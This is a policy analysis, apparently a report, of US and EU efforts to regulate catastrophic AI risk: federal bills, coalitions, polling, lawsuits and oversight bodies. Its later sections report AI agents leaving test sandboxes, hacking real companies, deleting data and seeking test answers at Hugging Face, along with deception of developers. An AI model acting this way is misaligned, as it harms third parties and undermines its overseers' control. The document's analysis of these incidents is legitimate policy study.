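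Under the bill, a developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it complies. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also let a licensed private body assess whether its precautions are adequate. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard is loose, because a model with large enough expected benefits could pass despite a serious chance of disaster.

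The bill defined catastrophic risk more narrowly than the draft but required developers to report more kinds of incidents. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had noted that the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, as state laws do, and that reportable incidents did not include a model deceiving its developer. The bill added both the single-incident limit and the reporting of deception.

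The July bill also narrowed preemption. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the bill generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. In 2025, state laws on automated decisions and on frontier safety had faced the same ban. Under this bill, laws on automated decisions were mostly safe from preemption, but new state laws on frontier safety could still be preempted.

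On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a revised outline that makes federal law only a minimum and lets stricter state laws survive. The concession is large, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the change is better evidence of Democrats' confidence after the midterms than of any change of mind among Republicans.

### The White House accord

Meanwhile, the administration dealt with the companies directly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

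The accord includes outside audits, which were among the duties that California dropped, so on paper it goes further than SB 53. But a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, and a president can end the arrangement as easily as Trump ended Biden's rules on federal AI.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing the automation of AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation but argued that only legislation could bind all of them (Schiff, 2026).

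The companies did not all want strict regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a campaign group on the safety side, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. It also circulated a draft federal bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. No bank played a comparable role in the campaigns over automated decisions, so industry concessions are harder to tell from campaigners' wins in the campaigns on catastrophic AI risk.

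### The midterms and three bills

In September, senators of both parties had AI bills but no timetable for a vote on any of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

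Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, does not think the issue of AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's main campaign group, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups favouring safety rules did well. Since Democrats did well almost everywhere, it is hard to know how much the safety groups' money achieved. The results may still change how members of Congress behave if, as Hashim expects, they become less afraid of the industry's spending.

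A month later there were three serious bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
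| Who tests the models | Independent verification bodies | Independent verification bodies | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Models must meet government standards |

The SAFE AI Act contains several provisions that California gave up in 2024 and some that SB 1047 never had. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and the government could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. The sponsors argued partly from recent events, while SB 1047's supporters could point only to harms they expected. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

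In November Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first months of 2027. Democrats could overcome a filibuster with a handful of Republican votes, but they would need many more to override a veto, so President Trump's view still matters a great deal. Hashim's newsletter favours such laws.

Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. Opponents of Colorado's 2024 act used a similar delay to have it replaced. The three bills will also lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

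## Whether the coalitions and arguments transfer to catastrophic risk

Supporters will need allies to pass any of the three federal bills in the new Congress. Campaigners on automated decisions won with four kinds of coalition, each of which relied on conditions that catastrophic-risk campaigners only partly meet.

### Four coalitions

In the GDPR negotiation, a network of privacy groups had a sympathetic rapporteur, Albrecht, who drafted Parliament's position. Catastrophic-risk campaigners have also had sympathetic drafters, such as Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 in California. But drafters can't control what others do with the text. The Council removed Parliament's strictest profiling provisions, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

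Unlikely allies can help at that stage. In *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union*, Christou and Rashid studied the GDPR's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have their data erased. Consumer groups and Commissioner Reding wanted strong duties on companies that had made the data public. EDRi feared that such duties would make private companies decide what stays online. Facebook and eBay also objected, mainly because compliance would be difficult. The Council settled on a weaker duty to inform other companies of the request. Christou and Rashid conclude that such "strange bedfellows" tend to get more of what they want. They compared stated preferences with the outcome and do not claim to show what caused it.

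The alliance won only the narrower duty its members agreed on. Safety groups face a similar trade-off with Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 after legislators left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

The coalition against SyRI combined organisations entitled to sue, well-known writers and a union with members in the neighbourhoods the government had scanned. Catastrophic-risk campaigners have public figures and some union support, but no equivalent of the Rotterdam residents, who could learn from a leaflet that the state had already examined them.

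The closest match may be the opposition to data centres. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against them, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder. Each group has a site to defend, and a local body can usually refuse permission to build. But the residents mostly object to water use, electricity bills and noise, and blocking one data centre does not change how a company tests its models.

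Local allies mattered most in the campaign against police face recognition. In spring 2018 the ACLU of Northern California published records showing that Amazon was marketing the technology to police. More than 85 racial justice, faith, civil rights and immigrants' groups quickly joined the campaign, Ozer writes. Twenty local bans followed. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft paused sales, and for three consecutive years the coalition defeated California bills to authorise police use. Ozer, whose team ran part of the campaign, says the groups joined so quickly because of relationships that had taken years to build.

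The campaign also depended on city councils having power over their own police. No city controls what a frontier developer trains. The nearest substitute is state legislatures, which Congress can override. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) says that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on building coalitions. That is a little harsh, since Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic inequality, co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, but sponsoring a bill together is a much smaller commitment than the long cooperation Ozer describes.

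The broad defensive coalition transfers best because its members only have to agree on what they oppose, as in the 2025 fight over the federal ban on state AI laws. It works when every member has something to lose, so musicians and child-safety groups will have less reason to fight if Congress returns to the narrower preemption in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act.

### Four arguments

French legislators in the 1970s argued from dignity, saying that people should make decisions about people, so they did not need evidence of widespread harm. This argument does not carry over easily to catastrophic risk, because an engineered pandemic would be just as bad if a person had approved every step. The related demand for human control is more useful. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works on public awareness of AI risk, found that 70% want humans to keep control of decisions, according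 to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. That answer could refer to a loan officer or to a laboratory's safety team, so it helps to recruit allies but gives legislators little guidance.

The discrimination argument is the hardest to transfer. ProPublica could compare the software's errors for Black and white defendants, and the groups that challenged Facebook's housing adverts could rely on existing civil rights laws. If a disaster affects everyone, there is no comparison group, and no long-established law prohibits creating the risk of such a disaster.

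Scandals that reveal a hidden practice should transfer better, because outsiders know little about the models that developers use internally. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may matter for this reason. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by a career climate campaigner, argues that a crisis changes little without a movement to keep up the pressure. Its example is an OpenAI system that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People were shocked, others replied that the guardrails had been off on purpose, and the story dropped out of the news. The political response has been faster than the essay would suggest, since the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have already used the hacking incidents during tests to argue for their bill. But the bill has not become law, so the essay may yet prove right.

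A scandal can also produce bad law. In the commentary *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), a former TikTok safety employee, cites Germany's law on illegal online speech as a blunt rule written in response to a crisis.

The argument for preventing a future harm succeeded in France in 1978 and Illinois in 2008, when few companies depended on the practices being regulated. Frontier developers now have large businesses to protect. Newsom accepted the case for prevention even as he vetoed SB 1047. It therefore seems easier to persuade politicians that prevention is sensible than to get them to accept a particular restriction.

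### Concern and salience

People can tell pollsters they worry about AI and never think about it when voting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in various polls, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But it also reports that when Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

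Polls from 2026 show concern about AI in general and stronger feelings about its local or personal effects. RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, reported that a June survey of 2,055 British adults found people becoming more cautious. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% were worried about job losses and 27% about misaligned AI, the lowest figure for any concern listed.

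Estimates of how many people fear a loss of control differ widely. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that Seismic found concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe it as steady. The questions may have differed, and people may not have firm views on a technology they do not understand well, a problem FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) found in its own research.

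Even people who take extinction seriously may not make preventing it their top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

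Two experiments tested which AI harms might move people to act.

| | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements |
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Method | Choose the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times | Read about AI harms, then measure willingness to act |
| Highest | Jobs, followed by children | Environmental harms (100) |
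| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | Last (14) |

Extinction came last among the harms compared in both countries. Both experiments ranked harms against one another, so the extinction message may still have an effect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the source of the British result, also reports that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

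The disagreement over jobs is a reason not to assume that Americans' choices between slogans predict their behaviour. In the American focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not a political matter. Campaigners on catastrophic risk would need to know whether someone who signs a petition because of jobs or water would also support an outside audit of a frontier model, and neither experiment shows this.

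*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts about 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition that helped stop a data centre in Pennsylvania. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day.

A longer conversation can change minds, at least among people who choose to have one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about a book on extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs. But the audience was already unusually worried, and a campaign cannot get most voters to attend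 such an event.

### Who stands in for the victim

Earlier campaigns had victims the public could picture, such as a refused borrower or a blocked driver. People generally respond more strongly to one identified victim than to a statistic, which puts campaigns about a future catastrophe at a disadvantage.

Someone harmed by a different AI failure can fill part of the gap. Trippenbach and colleagues point to Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. They found that searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until news coverage of AI and suicide in August 2025. His case strongly supports rules on how chatbots interact with children, but it supports rules on biological weapons much less directly, and voters may feel misled if campaigners use his case to win those rules.

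Fiction can also supply victims. The 1983 film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear war and helped change opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues think it worked because audiences already knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. A film about losing control of AI would have no such memory to draw on, and science fiction has made the subject easy to dismiss.

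A better substitute may be an organisation that a model has attacked. If an AI agent locked a hospital out of its records, the victims would include staff and patients who could be named, and frontier rules are meant to prevent that kind of failure. So far the known victims have mostly been technology companies, which attract less sympathy.

### The dispute between rights and safety advocates

Some people hold that AI's present and future harms have the same causes and therefore need the same remedies. A few companies decide what to build, know more about it than anyone outside, and profit from releasing it early. A tool that rejects job applicants unchecked and an agent that hacks a hospital are both products that nobody supervised properly. On this view, outside testing, incident reports, whistleblower protection and legal liability would help with both.

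This argument is convincing about institutions, because an inspector who can demand documents, or an employee who can safely report a danger, is useful whatever the harm. It is less convincing about the tests, because calculating whether a hiring tool selects fewer women doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The two sides can also want opposite things from disclosure, since a rejected applicant needs the details of the decision, while publishing the details of a weapons test could help an attacker.

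Others hold that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from people whom AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, made an early version of this argument in March 2023, in reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They said the harms came from the choices of companies using AI now, and included the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Critics also argue that a company warning that its product could end the world is advertising how powerful the product is, and can then welcome rules on distant dangers while resisting rules on its current business.

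Experiments do not support the claim that talk of existential risk distracts the public from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Participants remained more worried about present harms than future catastrophes, as Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports.

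Legislators' time is limited, though, and the critics have a better case in the European record. Considering large-scale discrimination ended up optional in the code of practice, and the 2026 omnibus delayed the duties for hiring and credit software but not those for the most capable models. There are other explanations, including that the technical standards were late and that the AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through the delayed duties. Still, people who campaigned for those duties have reason to feel passed over.

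The claim that talk of catastrophic risk flatters AI companies is harder to defend, because Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which dealt entirely with catastrophic harm. Companies seem to welcome discussion of the subject but oppose bills that would let someone stop a release.

Money is a further source of resentment, though there is little good evidence about it. Disha Verma, who researches AI policy in India, told CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* that funders of all kinds will pay for work on safety institutes and guardrails, but that when researchers ask whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all, "There is no money for that research." This is one person's experience. Only 17% of the civil society organisations in the same 2026 survey tried to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI, and about a third wanted to but did not. Many lacked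 money and staff with the right skills.

Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. That figure compares both kinds of campaigners, taken together, with the whole industry, so it does not show how funding is split between the two kinds. Industry clearly has far more money. Social Change Lab raised about $240,000 in a year for its work on several movements, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, while the industry's campaign group Leading the Future started with more than $100 million.

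The two camps have worked together, mostly to stop something or to support a single short demand. Both opposed exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act, and both fought the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Obama's national security adviser. Signing required little commitment, however, and the signatories did not have to agree on how a regulator would enforce the ban.

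### Experts or a mass movement

A third position is that quiet expert work achieves more than mass campaigning. In the 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that useful policy on frontier AI keeps changing with the technology, while a mass movement needs a simple demand and treats any change to it as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been out of date within two years. People who joined because they worried about jobs or disliked technology companies would soon outnumber those who cared about safety, and would steer the movement toward other goals. Leicht also warns that opponents would blame careful researchers for the behaviour of the most extreme protesters.

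The history of automated decisions partly supports this position. The Commission's 2012 data protection proposal favoured privacy groups before the public was paying attention, and regulators' guidelines later did much to repair Article 22. Quiet persuasion also seems to suit the extinction argument, which does badly with the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the British campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used that argument to get more than 100 parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

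But gains won by experts can disappear quickly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) gives the example of Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. By contrast, Britain's Online Safety Act has survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits public support for protecting children. A rule can also last without a mass movement, as Article 22 has so far, helped by the people and regulators already using it. A new law on frontier models would have few such users, so it may depend more on public support in its first years.

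Leicht credits popular opposition for the defeat of the 2025 ban on state laws, and argues that it worked because politicians believed it was spontaneous. If funders were seen to have organised it, politicians could have ignored it. Leicht therefore prefers groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which began as a youth organisation. The earlier coalitions worked in a similar way, with a union speaking for drivers or a patients' foundation for its members.

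Extreme protest can sometimes help moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits it with raising the profile of home insulation, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen if the public can tell the groups apart, but doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where the same funders might support both. The risk to moderates became concrete in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist reportedly connected to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

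### Lessons from other campaigns

Writers on AI safety have drawn many lessons from older movements, but few have tested them. Social Change Lab wrote in its funding proposal, published by Manifund, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. It planned message experiments and a comparison with campaigns on nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and biotechnology. The 2026 British experiment is a start, but it tested messages rather than the lessons from older movements.

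The climate comparison is the most developed. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against tying a campaign to a single threshold. Many people came to see the 1.5°C warming target as a cliff edge, and when the 2024 temperature exceeded it, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. Predictions of a date for human-level AI could cause the same trouble. The essay also acknowledges two differences. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, which should make AI easier to regulate. But AI's possible benefits, such as new medicines, make restraint harder to argue for. These are a practitioner's reflections, and the advice on thresholds seems sound mainly because Leicht, who is on the opposite side of the argument about movements, gives the same advice.

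Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), by Social Change Lab, lists what movements need: grievances, a triggering event, leaders, resources and political openings. The list is sensible but could describe almost any successful movement after the fact. The article also mistakes the order of events when it says activists used the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit to force cities like San Francisco to ban face recognition. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, eight months after San Francisco passed its ban.

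In 2018 the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, coincided with a California ballot initiative on privacy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recounts how legislators passed a privacy law within a week to keep the stricter initiative off the ballot. The scandal, the deadline and the threat of a worse alternative for business all mattered. Catastrophic-risk campaigners have had incidents, but without a deadline or a worse alternative for business. The post also argues that a visible harm to children can lead to much broader regulation, as happened with the Online Safety Act after the death of the teenager Molly Russell. But that law broadened from one kind of online harm to others, which is a shorter step than from chatbots to the training of frontier models. The post concedes that years of pressure over American gun violence did not produce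 comparable results.

The European campaign against GM crops is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to stop a technology, because it largely succeeded before anyone had shown serious harm. In the late 1990s, public opposition grew quickly after the mad cow disease crisis, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, several governments imposed their own bans, and the EU approved almost no new GM products between 1998 and 2004. Shoppers gave up very little, since the crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, whereas many people use AI every day. American campaigners made similar arguments against the same crops at the same time, but American farmers planted them on a vast scale.

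## Whether the lawsuits and regulators transfer to catastrophic risk

People who won court cases over automated decisions generally had four things. They had standing, meaning that the law let them bring the case. They could invoke a legal norm that already bound the other side, such as the right to private life in the SyRI case or due process in Idaho. They could force disclosure, or persuade a judge to hold the secrecy against whoever kept it. The court could also order an effective remedy. Standing is the hardest of these to get before a disaster happens.

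### Suing over the future

In 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns on AI safety, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to bar OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted safety measures. The court dismissed his complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

Federal courts require an injury that has happened or is "certainly impending", and Hunt had mostly alleged things that AI "could" or "may" do. The injury also has to affect the claimant personally, but Hunt had described risks to everyone in Hawaii, and the judge did not accept his expertise as a substitute. An order against OpenAI would not have helped much either, because other companies could have kept selling comparable systems. The judge quoted a Californian colleague who had told the claimants in a similar case that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

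Hunt represented himself, and the judge let him amend most of his claims, so a better-prepared case might get further. But the judge's reasoning would apply even more strongly to an engineered pandemic, which threatens everyone equally.

Legislators could make it easier to sue. The judge distinguished Hunt's case from a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases, partly because Congress had authorised the kind of challenge Massachusetts brought. A statute could likewise let people or NGOs sue when a developer skips a required safety test, much as Illinois lets people sue over a fingerprint taken without consent. Federal courts might still require proof of a concrete injury, so this right to sue would be more useful in state courts. California's SB 53 does not include it.

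### The Urgenda ruling

The leading precedent on diffuse future harm is the case that Urgenda, an environmental foundation, brought against the Netherlands in 2013 for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

The Dutch judges rejected objections much like those that defeated Hunt. Like the SyRI coalition, Urgenda could sue in the public interest, so it did not have to name anyone climate change would hurt. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect people from a "real and immediate" risk to their lives, and the court took "immediate" to mean that the risk threatens people directly, even if it takes decades to materialise. The government argued that Dutch emissions were too small a share of the world's to matter.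 The court answered that every country must do its part, since otherwise each could make the same excuse.

A court hearing a similar claim about AI would have trouble setting the remedy. The judges could order a 25% cut because the UN's climate panel had found that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25% to 40%, and the Dutch government had accepted that range in international talks. There is no agreed figure for AI. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That would help a claimant prove that a government knows of the danger, but it does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45% for a similar reason. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit emissions, but found that the science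 did not establish a percentage for a single company.

A claimant might do better to ask for a procedure, such as requiring the government to have the most capable models independently tested. The Idaho judge ordered something similar when he told the state to test its budget tool. Judges could still decline to treat AI like climate change. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights let a Swiss association sue over climate policy, but it justified this by special features of climate change.

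American campaigners cannot really use this route, because the US constitution mostly restrains the government and does not oblige it to protect people from private companies. They need laws that bind the companies themselves.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Families who blame a chatbot for a death have an obvious injury, so the main disputes in their cases are whether the chatbot caused the death and what duty the company owed them. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law, a litigation group whose role is a little like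 noyb's in Europe, has brought more than a dozen suits against OpenAI with other lawyers, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

The families' claims against OpenAI rest largely on ordinary product liability law, and the courts have not yet settled whether that law makes the company responsible. A ruling for the families would help later claimants in a catastrophe case, because it would establish that a developer can be liable for what its model tells people.

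Foreseeability may be harder to prove. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen would probably make a similar argument. But the developer's own safety framework would weaken that defence, because it would have listed biological weapons as a risk to test for. This may be one of the more useful effects of requiring companies to publish frameworks.

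Judges can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. Her lawyer said this took less than one business day. But she could identify one threatened person and one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, while someone worried about a future model can't identify either.

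### The intrusions of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. The models were given a simulated hacking exercise and were meant to have no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them online. One attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security vendor's database.

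These organisations suffered the kind of concrete injury that Hunt could not show. Anthropic says it notified all of them, so they know they may have a claim, but none appears to have sued.

The litigation has focused on OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It had not sued by the end of September. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told *WIRED* that there were "structural reasons" for this, according to the incident tracker Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). He may have meant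 commercial reasons, since Hugging Face depends on the AI industry, whereas a blocked Uber driver has less reason to hold back from suing.

LASST sued in Hugging Face's place on 29 September. To show an injury of its own, it argued that its staff had diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In 2023, California's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as an injury under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view for federal courts in 2024, so LASST had good reason to choose a state court.

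LASST also had a clear rule to rely on, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal in California. A state law in force since January 2026 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, and Whitmer hopes it will push companies across the industry to change how they develop models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

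Public officials can sue without showing that they were hurt. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. He wants a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

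Bonta relied mainly on laws much older than SB 53, as Derek Mobley did in his suit against Workday. This may be because SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that hurt nobody may therefore fall outside SB 53, even though legislators wrote it for this subject.

Other states have raised the intrusion in complaints about children. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to young users, and Iowa added a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Florida went furthest when it asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). A claimant with a present injury could obtain protection against a future one this way, but a judge would have to make the large inference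 that harm to ChatGPT's users justifies an order about models that do not exist yet.

### Getting the documents

The Uber drivers could use the GDPR's access right to find out how software had treated them. Nobody has a similar right to see a model's safety tests. A private claimant in the United States usually gets internal documents only after surviving a motion to dismiss, and Hunt's case did not survive one.

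Attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they sue, and California's subpoena produced some information. According to Attorney General Bonta, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He also accuses the company of withholding most of what he asked for. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's answers were "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that even the largest state gets results slowly when it uses a subpoena.

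Companies also sue to avoid disclosure. xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and LASST and 28 scholars and groups have asked the appeals court to uphold that decision.

### Regulators and the evaluators inside the companies

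European claimants could also turn to data protection authorities, which are independent, must handle complaints and can impose fines. No body that oversees frontier developers has all three of these features.

| Body | Who appoints its people | Who pays | What it can do | Who can silence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | National parliaments or governments, for fixed terms | National budgets | Investigate complaints, ban uses of data, fine up to 4% of turnover | Nobody lawfully, though courts can overturn its decisions |
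| EU AI Office | The European Commission | EU budget | Demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw them, fine up to 3% of turnover | The Commission's leaders |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards body NIST | The Commerce Department | Congress | Test models by agreement with developers | The commerce secretary |
| State offices in California and New York | Governors, while voters elect the attorneys general who enforce the law | State budgets, plus fees on developers in New York | Receive incident reports, after which attorneys general can seek penalties | Governors, and confidentiality rules for the reports |
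| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Mainly METR's donors | Work with employee-like access and publish reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Each organisation | Varies | Work within an agreed scope and publish reports | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

EU law protects data protection authorities from the governments that fund them. The CJEU ruled against Germany in 2010 because its states supervised some of their authorities, and against Hungary in 2014 because it had ended its commissioner's term early. The AI Office is less protected because its staff work for the Commission, which also wants European AI companies to grow and proposed the 2026 omnibus. CAISI is even more exposed, because the Trump administration, which renamed it from the AI Safety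 Institute in 2025, could change its priorities again without asking Congress.

Campaigners would also lack a formal right to complain. A data protection authority that mishandles a complaint may have to defend itself in court, as Hesse's did against OQ. Under the AI Act, only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about its developer. An NGO can write to the office, but it cannot sue if the office does not act.

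The evaluators inside the companies can see the most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access much like an employee's and compares them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

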